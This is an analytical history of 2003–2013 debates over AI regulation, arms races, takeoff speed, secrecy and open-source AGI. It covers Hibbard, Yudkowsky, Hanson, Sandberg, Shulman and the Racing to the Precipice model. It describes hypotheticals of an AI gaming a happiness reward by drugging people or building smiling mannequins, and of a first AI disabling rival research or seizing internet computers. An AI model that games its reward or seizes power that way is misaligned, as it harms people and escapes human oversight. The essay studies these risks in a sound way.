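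Hibbard's defence of government inspectors was weaker. He pointed out that people expect the government to regulate nuclear power stations. But inspectors can check a reactor because engineers know what makes one melt down, and nobody in 2003 knew what to look for in the design of a mind. He also mentioned that Americans had used the democratic process to stop building new nuclear plants, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone on SL4 who was afraid of regulators.

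### Hibbard's draft law

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged those who proposed regulating AI to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no one who had ever proposed regulating AI had met this challenge. Hibbard replied three days later, after admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

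Hibbard's rule covered any machine that learns, meaning its responses change over time, and can carry out at least *N* operations per second, where he guessed *N* should be about 10¹⁵. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value, the thing it learns to get more of. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more than *N* operations per second could apply for an exemption and submit to inspection.

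He described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build these machines, perhaps with several competing designs. In the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced the inspectors that the design complied. In both, the National Academies would oversee the review of every design. Treaties would extend the system abroad and set up an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

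Hibbard proposed catching outlaws by monitoring chips and experts. Few factories can make chips, although chips are used everywhere, so he proposed that every chip faster than *N*/1,000 or *N*/10,000 should contain a circuit to detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one problem. The chip would then stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. He took the idea from a copy-protection scheme that he opposed. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and allow them only in inspected server centres. He thought the police could find the experts through informers, since people on secret projects take bribes and fall out with each other.

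Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first at facilities like one he cited that ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, about the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world. His limit was 25 times that speed, so the law would have applied to nobody in 2003. But the limit was fixed, and by the mid-2020s a single AI chip could exceed it.

Hibbard listed several "wild cards" that could defeat the scheme. Goertzel's company Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. The PlayStation example is a serious objection because each console is far too slow to need the detection circuit, yet a million together would exceed the limit. Sony rated the console at about 6 billion operations per second,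 which gives a total of 6 × 10¹⁵, well over the limit. The main obstacle would have been slow connections between the consoles, which Hibbard's rule did not regulate.

Yudkowsky criticized the goal rather than its enforcement. He replied that an AI whose goal was to see happy faces could give everyone a euphoric drug, or fill space with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that smile. He argued that the design would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people, but that the AI would kill them once it was strong enough. Hibbard answered on 30 May that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness means things like a loving family, enough food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

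Yudkowsky clearly had the stronger argument. A machine with a good model of the world can predict what makes people happy, but it will use the model to raise its reinforcement value, which under the draft law is a score for faces and voices. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as about the sound, so he wouldn't replace her. The law would also have required every AI to start with this goal, so even competing designs would have shared the fault.

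The objection doesn't affect most of the draft, though. The licences, inspectors and chip controls don't depend on any theory of what goals an AI should have, and a government could have used them to slow everyone down until someone had a better theory. Hibbard replied, fairly, that any definition precise enough to enforce will be open to Yudkowsky's kind of attack, while builders could interpret SIAI's vaguer goals however they liked.

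### Contempt for democracy

The thread grew more heated. Samantha Atkins, a subscriber (not to be confused with SIAI's Brian Atkins), wrote on 21 May that most Americans believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She told Hibbard that his faith in them was touching. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. He cited Hibbard's draft law as an example of how democracy would get everyone killed.

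Hibbard linked to both messages as evidence that SIAI had contempt for the democratic process and for ordinary people. This attitude reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned that movements which claim to serve humanity while despising actual humans have always caused misery once they got power. He wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI.

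The messages do show contempt, and Atkins's argument rests mostly on it. Contempt isn't a good argument against regulation, because voters don't need to know algebra to have a competent regulator. Most of them know no pharmacology, and they still get safer medicines from an agency that employs people who do. Yudkowsky instead thought that officials with the voters behind them would lack the humility to notice that their mandate doesn't change how nature works. That could be true, but it applies just as well to a confident researcher, and voters can at least dismiss the official.

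Hibbard's choice between Congress and SIAI was also a bit unfair, since he didn't think SIAI was likely to win. By his own reasoning, the real alternative to Congress was a large company or the military. He made a better argument for democracy in the message with the draft law. If AI grew quickly without instantly displacing governments, a frightened public might push those governments into a violent conflict over it, and people resist changes that others force on them. Getting the public's consent early is therefore a safety measure, even for someone who doubts its judgement.

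The quarrel eventually cooled. According to the list of his writings on *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard asked in 2006 for the Singularity Summit to include a speaker who favoured regulating AI, and in 2008 he wrote a paper on open-source AI. In 2012 he won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper at a conference, and that December he became a research associate there.

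### Goertzel's explanation

Goertzel suggested on 23 May that the underlying disagreement was about how quickly true AI would arrive. If it arrived gradually, in a soft takeoff, regulation and careful peer review, the safeguards Hibbard was exploring, could do some good. SIAI was mostly talking about a hard takeoff, which would leave no time for them. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, and admitted that this wasn't very reassuring.

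Hibbard accepted the point and firmly expected progress to be slow. He thought the first intelligent machines were decades away, because nobody had worked out how to connect a program's symbols to experience, such as the word "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He expected years or even decades more between those machines and the Singularity, so Yudkowsky had guessed right about at least part of the third assumption. Hibbard's main reason was that wisdom takes experience. Humans need decades to mature, and a superintelligence might need even more experience than they do. But the dangerous AI Hibbard described would talk to huge numbers of people at once, so it might gain experience faster than a human child, who has only one body to learn with.

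He didn't want regulation yet, because he thought it would be counterproductive when no laboratory had anything close to real intelligence. He expected the political will to appear only when machines began to surprise people. After that, he could imagine a federal project on the scale of the defence budget, which was then $0.4 trillion a year. He thought no outlaw could match that while hiding its computers and staff. He called countries that didn't regulate "a disturbing problem" and hoped that more of the world would be democratic by then.

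Goertzel was largely right. Yudkowsky had said on 10 May that programs incapable of rapid self-improvement didn't worry him, and that he might write off disputes over them "as ordinary politics". Hibbard conceded that regulation would be too late if everything happened too quickly for governments to react.

But Hibbard needs both time and an AI whose faults show up while it is still weak. In Yudkowsky's mannequins example, they don't, so even in a slow takeoff inspectors might see excellent test results for twenty years before a disaster. A hard takeoff doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's position either, because a careless company could set one off. That would be the worst outcome by anyone's account, and his only plans to prevent it were to persuade others and to finish first.

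### Sandberg's eight cases

In his post that August about spreading AI code, Sandberg treated speed as one of three questions. In his table of eight cases, a high threshold means that the first seed is hard to build.

| Case | Rapid self-improvement? | High threshold? | Effect | What Sandberg expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Small | AI improves gradually and never becomes very smart |
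| 2 | No | No | Large | Superintelligence is possible but needs a broad base of research |
| 3 | No | Yes | Small | Only a huge push gets anywhere, and few people see a reason to pay for it |
| 4 | No | Yes | Large | Only a huge push gets anywhere |
| 5 | Yes | No | Small | Small groups can succeed, and nobody tries very hard to control them |
| 6 | Yes | No | Large | Small groups can succeed, and governments that notice will try to stop them |
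| 7 | Yes | Yes | Small | Only large projects succeed, with little pressure to control them |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Large | Only large projects succeed, and they worry about each other |

Halfway through, Sandberg noticed that policy depends on how powerful people believe AI to be, so he redefined the last question to mean perceived power, which changed the table considerably. In case 5, governments might ignore small groups because they think AI is harmless, when it is about to transform the world. He thought that was roughly the situation in 2003, when officials either hadn't heard of seed AI or didn't believe in it.

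He gave no advice for the first four cases. For the case where seeds are easy, he advised optimists to publish, people who trust themselves to work in secret, and people who trust nobody to raise the alarm. Anyone who raised it should expect "marines kicking in doors", because in the political climate after 11 September the authorities would treat amateur AI like home-made biological weapons.

If seeds are hard to build, a believer needs a very large project, and Sandberg's examples were the Singularity Institute, a popular open-source effort and "selling out to North Korea". He argued that people should campaign in public if they expect to join a big central project they trust, or if they have a decent chance in a race between several projects, but should keep quiet if they distrust the big project.

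Sandberg concluded that people who believed in seed AI would mostly be quiet about it, so there were probably others working in cellars whom nobody had heard of. This is hard to test, because nobody would hear about such projects whether or not they existed. SIAI doesn't fit the prediction. Sandberg placed Yudkowsky in case 6, and Yudkowsky certainly thought he could do it right, yet he published hundreds of pages about his plans. The likely reason, which the scheme leaves out, is that SIAI was a charity and couldn't raise money for a project it wouldn't describe.

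The table also shows that each side's policy would do badly if the other side were right about how hard AI is to build. Hibbard believed it would take computers that cost billions, and he wanted the public to see how much was at stake. If seed AIs are easy to build, his campaign would lead the government to use force against the amateurs it could find and miss the rest. If he was right about the computers, a small private team like SIAI's would never have got far enough for its wisdom to matter.

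### One project for nanotechnology

For case 8, Sandberg had a worked example from nanotechnology. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), run by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, thought that the first molecular factory would take a large investment and that progress would be very fast afterwards. In the Federation of American Scientists' bulletin, the *FAS Public Interest Report* (2003), Phoenix estimated that a fully working factory might follow the first assembler in well under a year. Countries racing each other would be tempted to strike first, and every independent programme would give somebody another chance to bypass the safety rules. He suggested that the safest course might be "a single, international development effort".

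CRN didn't want the winner to keep the technology to itself. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed giving people a sealed factory about the size of a microwave oven, which would build only designs from a central library. The factory would check each design's cryptographic signature, report to a central controller and disable itself permanently if someone disconnected it. Anyone could invent new products out of ready-made blocks, but the design software wouldn't allow blocks smaller than about a billion atoms, which is too coarse for building an unrestricted factory. Phoenix and Treder thought people who already had cheap goods would feel much less need for a second, independent project, which would be easier than the first and far more dangerous.

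This is a clever compromise between publishing everything and locking it up, because it lets people use a technology without giving them the ability to reproduce it. Its weakness is that it depends on the restrictions holding in a great many factories. Phoenix and Treder admitted that one person who got round them could build an unrestricted factory and hand out copies.

Sandberg disagreed with much of CRN's plan, but he thought its reasoning would carry over to seed AI in case 8. By that reasoning, a central project should get there first, and governments should discourage competitors until the project could prevent them from succeeding. He expected such a project to become a template for the next technology, or to grow into a "Technology Authority" that excluded everyone else. The sealed factory has no obvious equivalent in AI. A factory can be limited to the designs in its library, whereas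 people want a seed AI precisely because it comes up with designs that nobody has approved. The central project would have to keep the AI to itself and hand out only what the AI made, which is a much more complete monopoly than CRN had in mind.

CRN's own figures also suggest that the threshold falls over time. Phoenix thought a successful programme would cost billions of dollars in 2003 but perhaps only $100 million ten years later, which many companies and countries could afford. So a technology can start in case 8 and move towards case 6 while countries are still negotiating. He thought molecular manufacturing might arrive in as little as ten years, and Treder warned in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT* that an international body to oversee it might take twenty years to set up.

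## How the expected speed of AI progress shaped views on races and secrecy, 2006 to 2013

Goertzel had suggested in 2003 that people disagreed about regulation because they disagreed about how quickly true AI would arrive. Over the next ten years, several writers worked out what different speeds of progress would imply. If one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, what mattered most was who ran it, how careful they were and whether anyone could steal their work. Laws and markets mattered more if many projects advanced together.

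Whether a lead widens depends on how capability grows. If one project is twice as capable as its nearest rival and both double every month, the leader stays twice as capable and one month ahead. But suppose capability also speeds up growth, so that twice the capability means twice the percentage growth rate. In this model, the leader's capability becomes infinite on a definite date, by which time the rival's has only doubled. Some limit would stop a real project first, but by then a small lead might have become enormous. The rival could still catch up by stealing the program, so a leader who expects this kind of growth has a strong reason for secrecy.

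### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky had a draft of his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" by the end of August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group to cooperate, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task.

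Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable and majoritarian ones took decades. He warned that history books make majoritarian strategies look easier than they are by leaving out most failed movements. He preferred local strategies because raising $100 million, though hard, is far easier than changing global politics. Speeding up a good technology requires only a local strategy, slowing down a bad one requires a majoritarian strategy, and giving up a technology altogether usually requires unanimity. This gave his old policy of selective support a stronger justification.

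Which strategy can work depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do, and nobody gets to choose that. Yudkowsky described four cases:

| What one unfriendly AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Strategy that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Limited damage | Protect people if most AIs are Friendly | Majoritarian |
| Limited damage | Protect people even if only one is Friendly, with help from human institutions | Local and fairly easy |
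| Wipe out humanity if it is the first past some threshold | Prevent this if a Friendly AI is first | Local and extremely difficult |
| Wipe out humanity whenever someone builds it | Neither defend people nor stop others from building more AIs | Unanimous, so hopeless |

For the majoritarian case, he suggested laws that would require researchers to report publicly how they planned to keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise them if their AIs caused damage. He had challenged supporters of regulation in 2003 to name one useful rule, and was now proposing rules himself, though only for a world in which the first powerful AI couldn't cause a global catastrophe.

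He considered the third case the most likely and called it a first-mover effect. In that case, the winner could become what Bostrom called a singleton, even if its lead was tiny. In one of his examples, an AI works out protein folding three days before its rival, gets nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, and uses those six hours to disable the rival's research. In another, the first AI to take over the internet's computers keeps every other AI out.

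Yudkowsky also argued that people who doubted there would be a sudden jump in AI ability should still plan for one. An AI designed to stay Friendly through a jump should also stay Friendly if it grows slowly, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars, but the reverse may not hold. If no jump came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly.

That works for the engineering but not for the politics. By his own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so a group that spends those decades on a local project can't simply switch if progress turns out to be slow. It would have no movement, no allies in government and, if it had worked in secret, not much public trust.

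His position on restricting supercomputers had softened a little since his exchange with Hibbard. He still wouldn't argue for limits on their use in AI research, but he wouldn't put much effort into fighting such limits, because he didn't expect careful builders to need these machines. He was more worried about what ordinary researchers were producing. He especially feared a stock of powerful, publicly available techniques that could be combined to make an unfriendly AI but were no use for making a Friendly one.

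### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky used the example of the first nuclear reactor to show how a slow field could produce a sudden jump. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942, stacking uranium and graphite in layers. A chain reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, is below 1. Fermi correctly calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

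Yudkowsky applied the same number to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further ones on average, one improvement starts a chain of about 1,700 before the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing. The programmers might see no difference in their work between the two cases, just as Fermi's team had added the last layer in the same way as the others. He argued that judging the speed of a future AI by the speed of AI research was like confusing the speed of physicists with the speed of neutrons.

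This is a good reason not to take comfort from slow progress, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion. Fermi could calculate *k* in advance, whereas nobody in 2008 could even measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. That speedup may also shrink as an AI uses up the easy improvements.

Fermi's reactor was also quite manageable because its intensity doubled only every two minutes. He shut it down after 28 minutes, when 14 doublings would have multiplied the intensity about 16,000 times. The doubling was this slow because a small share of the neutrons arrive several seconds late. Without them, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Waiting for experiments to run or chips to be manufactured might slow an AI in a similar way. Yudkowsky expected a fast mind to find ways round such delays, and imagined one ordering custom DNA by post and building primitive nanotechnology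 within about a week. He admitted that this was only a scenario he had thought of.

### Hanson's evidence from past growth

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about speed at much greater length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" imitates the sound of an AI shooting upwards in capability.

Hanson started with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff use their tools to make better tools, repeat the process, and keep the results secret until the company can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext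 and video conferencing to an amazed audience, but a few years later the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed.

Hanson thought Engelbart had the key insights, but that most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who make and use the tools. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work hadn't fed back into itself strongly enough. This is a fair reply, because a computer mouse doesn't make its inventor more intelligent, but it doesn't show that an AI project could do without the small insights.

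Hanson's other evidence was the long history of growth. He counted four times when growth had suddenly become much faster: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he extrapolated that the next change would take a few years at most and that the new doubling time would be between a week and a month.

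Hanson expected rapid change. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year, so a bill that took a parliament a year to pass would take effect in a very different world. But he doubted that one small team would account for all the growth. If he was right, people would need to settle the rules on property and competition before the change began.

He also wrote that a winner's lead shrinks if competitors leak information, use the same standards, depend on each other for supplies or own shares in each other. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry had much less unequal results. He thought the later results were less unequal mainly because information had become easier to copy.

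He advised anyone afraid of a single winner to encourage whatever narrows the gap between projects. Every leak makes it less likely that one project will end up in charge, so his advice is a safety argument for openness and goes against the usual case for secrecy.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but added that people share less when they have different values and each hopes to be the first to reach "the Holy Grail". Engelbart could happily show the mouse to fellow scientists, but two AI projects that each expected to decide the future would have much less reason to help each other. The leaks Hanson was counting on might therefore stop when they mattered most.

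### Yudkowsky's case from self-improvement

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extrapolating from past growth to a period when growth would have a different cause. Natural selection produced cats, which did nothing to improve the process. People invented science and use it to invent other things, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. Only a few developments, such as sex and writing, had improved the process of improvement, and progress sped up after each one. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the process continually. Yudkowsky expected such an AI either to get almost nowhere, if it was too weak to make useful changes, or to improve explosively.

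Hanson tested this theory against history. If Yudkowsky was right, the biggest jumps should have come with natural selection and human culture, and later ones should have been much smaller. But the jumps that came with humans, farming and industry were similar in size. Hanson also didn't believe that writing had caused farming, since few early farmers could write and what people wrote didn't help much with growing crops.

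This was one of the few points in the debate where somebody checked a prediction, and the result counted against Yudkowsky's theory. His best defence is that no earlier process had rewritten its own mind, so none was a proper test, but in that case those processes can't be evidence for his forecast either.

He thought the human brain offered better evidence. It is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, which suggested to him that evolution had not needed vastly more effort for each further gain in intelligence. Hanson called this "far from sufficient" to show that returns don't diminish. The example also supports Hanson's view in a way neither of them stressed, because a single human with no one to learn from is not much more powerful than a chimpanzee. People took over the planet by passing on what they had learned, the kind of sharing Hanson thought decisive.

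Yudkowsky had a better argument about the speed of thought. Computer chips had been getting faster for decades while the engineers designing them thought at human speed. If those engineers' minds ran on the newest chips, he argued, progress would surely accelerate. He complained that Hanson's paper on machine intelligence treated it as a growing supply of cheap labour and left out minds faster than human ones. Hanson answered that a simple model should combine the number of workers, their hours and how fast they think into one quantity of labour.

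Yudkowsky objected that nine women can't have a baby in one month. A hundred researchers are not equivalent to one who does a hundred years of thinking in a year, because many steps must be done in sequence. In a race, a project with very fast researchers could therefore finish work that no number of slower rivals could match. This advantage matters less if the fast researchers often have to wait for the outside world.

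### Who can copy whom

In a later post, "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that if progress consists of many small advances, a project that shares its discoveries with others benefits from all of theirs, while a secretive one has to out-invent everyone else combined. Common standards strengthen the effect because they make other people's discoveries easier to use.

Yudkowsky thought AIs would have trouble sharing improvements unless they had similar designs. As evidence, he pointed to the AI programs of 2008, which exchanged very little knowledge. He expected uploads, human minds running on computers, to have far more trouble, and biological people to be unable to take part at all. In an economy of such minds, he wrote, humans would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology.

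But he was talking about one AI absorbing another's skills. A rival that can copy and run the whole program doesn't need to do that. The harder it is to transfer skills between different designs, the more valuable a complete copy of the best design is. So Yudkowsky's scenario, in which one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world, depends on the project keeping its code from leaking as well as on how intelligence grows.

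### What each conceded

Near the start of Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

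Hanson conceded that long-term trends are only suggestive. He estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before, and he called his model of growth with machine intelligence "early and crude".

Yudkowsky admitted that his theory could support only loose, qualitative conclusions. When the two met in Oxford, Hanson had proposed checking the theory against past growth rates, and Yudkowsky was surprised because he had never thought of doing so. Yudkowsky also said in his chapter that he couldn't calculate how likely sharp jumps were.

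A 1 per cent chance would be enough to justify paying a few people to work on Friendly AI, which is why the two could agree on that. It doesn't settle what everyone else should do. If Hanson was right, secrecy would give up the benefits of shared progress in more than 99 cases out of 100 to guard against the rest. Someone could still choose secrecy if those rare cases meant extinction and secrecy prevented it, but a secret project might also cause it.

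### Shulman on arms races

Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at SIAI who had written guest posts for the debate, asked what governments would do if they came to expect an intelligence explosion. In July 2009 he presented "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), which Shulman wrote with Yudkowsky, Salamon and others, cited his paper for the danger of a race won by "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed".

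SIAI's emphasis had changed since Yudkowsky's exchange with Hibbard. Shulman's worry that rivals would cut corners resembles Hibbard's, but the resemblance is the only connection between them.

Yudkowsky and his co-authors thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would tempt countries to break it. They still included methods of international cooperation among the research worth starting early. These positions are consistent if cooperation means something less than a ban, such as a joint project or an agreement on minimum precautions.

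They also argued that governments might have very little time. If software is the last part of AI to be developed, there may be enough fast computers by the time somebody writes it to run many copies of the AI at high speed. In that case, countries would have to agree on any limits before the breakthrough, when it would be hardest to persuade them that limits were needed.

### A model of the race

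Shulman later co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a mathematical model of the danger in which several teams compete to build the first AI. The paper cites Yudkowsky's chapter for the claim that such an AI could be dangerous, so the influence is documented in this case. The journal *AI & Society* published a version of the paper in 2016.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success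 is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and both start with a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.009. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster, which reduces the gain by 0.005. The team still comes out about 0.004 ahead, so it has a reason to cut safety, and its rival has the same reason.

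Both teams keep cutting precautions until *s* = 0.5, where the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, yet each team is only as likely to win as if both had taken every precaution. For *n* teams, *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that, so A wins with a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If both teams know both figures, A chooses a safety level of only 0.3, the size of its lead, because at any higher level B could win by dropping nearly all its precautions. The risk is then 70 per cent.

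Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

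Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was always the safest condition. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. If so, the danger should grow as teams get nearer to AI and find out where they stand.

More teams usually means more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. In general, though, "Racing to the Precipice" recommended merging teams and building trust between them.

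They suggested that teams share more about their progress when skill counts for little and enmity is low, and keep it secret when either is higher. They warned in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, and the table shows how serious this could be. Two moderately hostile teams that know everything about each other have a 42 per cent risk. If secrecy makes them fully hostile, the risk rises to 67 per cent when each knows only its own capability, and to 50 per cent when neither knows even that.

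### What the model leaves out

Information in this model means knowing how capable the teams are, not having their code. Publishing the code would change those capabilities. If B could copy everything A had done, A's lead would fall to zero, and so would its safety level, for any amount of enmity. Within the model, that is a strong argument against openness. But safety in the model depends only on what the winning team chooses, so the model leaves out the main benefit of openness, which is that outsiders may find a fault the builders missed.

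Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged some of their model's simplifications. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that teams know a capability either exactly or not at all, and that no team hates a rival enough to prefer a disaster to that rival winning. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Readers of the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* objected that developers need some kinds of safety just to make an AI that works, and one proposed adding a government regulator.

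In the first two-team case, a regulator that held both teams to a safety level of 0.9 would cut the risk from 50 to 10 per cent without changing either team's chance of winning, so both would have reason to welcome it. Yudkowsky's earlier objection still applies, because inspectors would have to be able to measure *s*.

The model's largest assumption is that only the first AI matters, a point Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in the autumn of 2008. If Hanson was right, a team that came second could copy the winner, trade with it or own part of it, and so would lose much less. In the model this amounts to lower enmity, which always reduces the risk.

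## The case for open-source AGI and the replies to it, 2008 to 2012

In 2008, five years before the race model appeared, Hibbard argued at a workshop on the social effects of AGI that an AI's code should be published. He wanted everyone to be able to examine every design, whereas in 2003 he had wanted government inspectors to do so.

### Designers as humanity's agents

*Open Source AI* (Hibbard, 2008) argues that superhuman machines should be open source because whoever designs or pays for them is making decisions for all of humanity, whether they like it or not. Hibbard expected the machines to take every job and enrich their owners. He also expected people to buy artificial extensions for their brains, until those who couldn't afford good ones no longer understood the language of politics. Experts often act as agents for other people, as officials do for citizens and managers do for shareholders.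 Agents may serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard wanted law and public opinion to treat the machines' designers and funders as humanity's agents too, which he thought required an open-source design.

This is a good argument for showing the public something, but it doesn't settle how much. Shareholders get audited accounts, and many democracies let a committee of legislators oversee the intelligence services in private. Inspectors could likewise review AI projects in private, but people would have to trust the inspectors, which they wouldn't have to do if the code were published.

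Hibbard's second argument was that publishing an AI design would help people find its errors. Yudkowsky wanted a design with a proof that the AI would stay friendly as it changed itself. Shane Legg had argued in 2006 that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard thought Legg's objection still applied, because intentions also have to exist in a physical machine. Without a proof, he thought, the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. He wanted the design published even if there was a proof, because proposed proofs often contain mistakes and outsiders could check that the design met the proof's conditions.

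One objection to open-source AGI is that malicious or incompetent people could use the code to build harmful AIs. Hibbard replied that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that "good guy" AIs should then prevent the bad ones. He expected democracies to develop AGI first, because they led in science and their governments controlled far more technology than anyone else. He still expected gradual progress, so voters would have time to get used to talking computers and household robots.

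If everyone has the same code, though, the good side can win only with better hardware or more staff, which is presumably why Hibbard relied on governments. Publishing the code then mainly helps voters see what their government is doing. It does little to spread power, since whoever owns the biggest computers still comes out ahead.

A company can beat its rivals by taking their customers, but a benign AI project would have to stop every dangerous copy, including any that a careless group runs before the project has finished its tests. Hibbard's reply works if progress is slow and defence is about as easy as attack, but he gave reasons only for the first assumption.

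He also considered nuclear weapons, the best precedent for secrecy, and accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from keeping their details secret. But bombs are useful only for killing, and an elite that used them would destroy wealth and lose its legitimacy, so those who hold the secrets have a reason not to use them. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose nothing and gain power. It could also use AI to stop others from developing their own, which is much harder to do with bombs.

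This shows that the people keeping an AI secret are more dangerous than the people keeping a nuclear secret. But nuclear secrets were kept because of the danger from outsiders, and the argument doesn't show that this danger is any smaller with AI. The point about stopping others even counts against publication, because if the first AI can prevent all later ones, the outcome depends on who finishes first, and published code helps whoever is in second place.

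Hibbard had released Vis5D, a 3-D visualisation program, as open source in 1989. None of his fears about it came true, users were generous, and the mailing lists never had a flame war. He called this evidence anecdotal. It also comes from a program that few people would want to misuse.

### OpenCog and its sponsor

SIAI wanted strict constraints on AI but despised politics, so Hibbard couldn't see how it would enforce them unless it planned to take control of the world before governments could react. He acknowledged that Goertzel had become its director of research in early 2007 and that it was now sponsoring an open-source AI project. The AGI-08 workshop programme lists a talk on that project, OpenCog, just before Hibbard's.

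In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that SIAI and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog in 2008. OpenCog stores knowledge in a network of weighted links. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described it as a mixture of explicit but uncertain logic and something closer to a neural network. They were using OpenCog to control virtual-world characters that had simple built-in demands for things like energy, certainty and company.

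In 2008 SIAI was paying for OpenCog, an open project, although in 2001 it had thought an AI needed a closed, tightly knit team. It had not entirely changed its view. Goertzel wrote that OpenCog was the only research he ever directed at SIAI, and that other people always directed the rest. The relationship faded after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. SIAI decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel eventually gave up his title. He didn't mention danger as a reason. By 2012, Goertzel and Pitt reported that SIAI preferred closed approaches.

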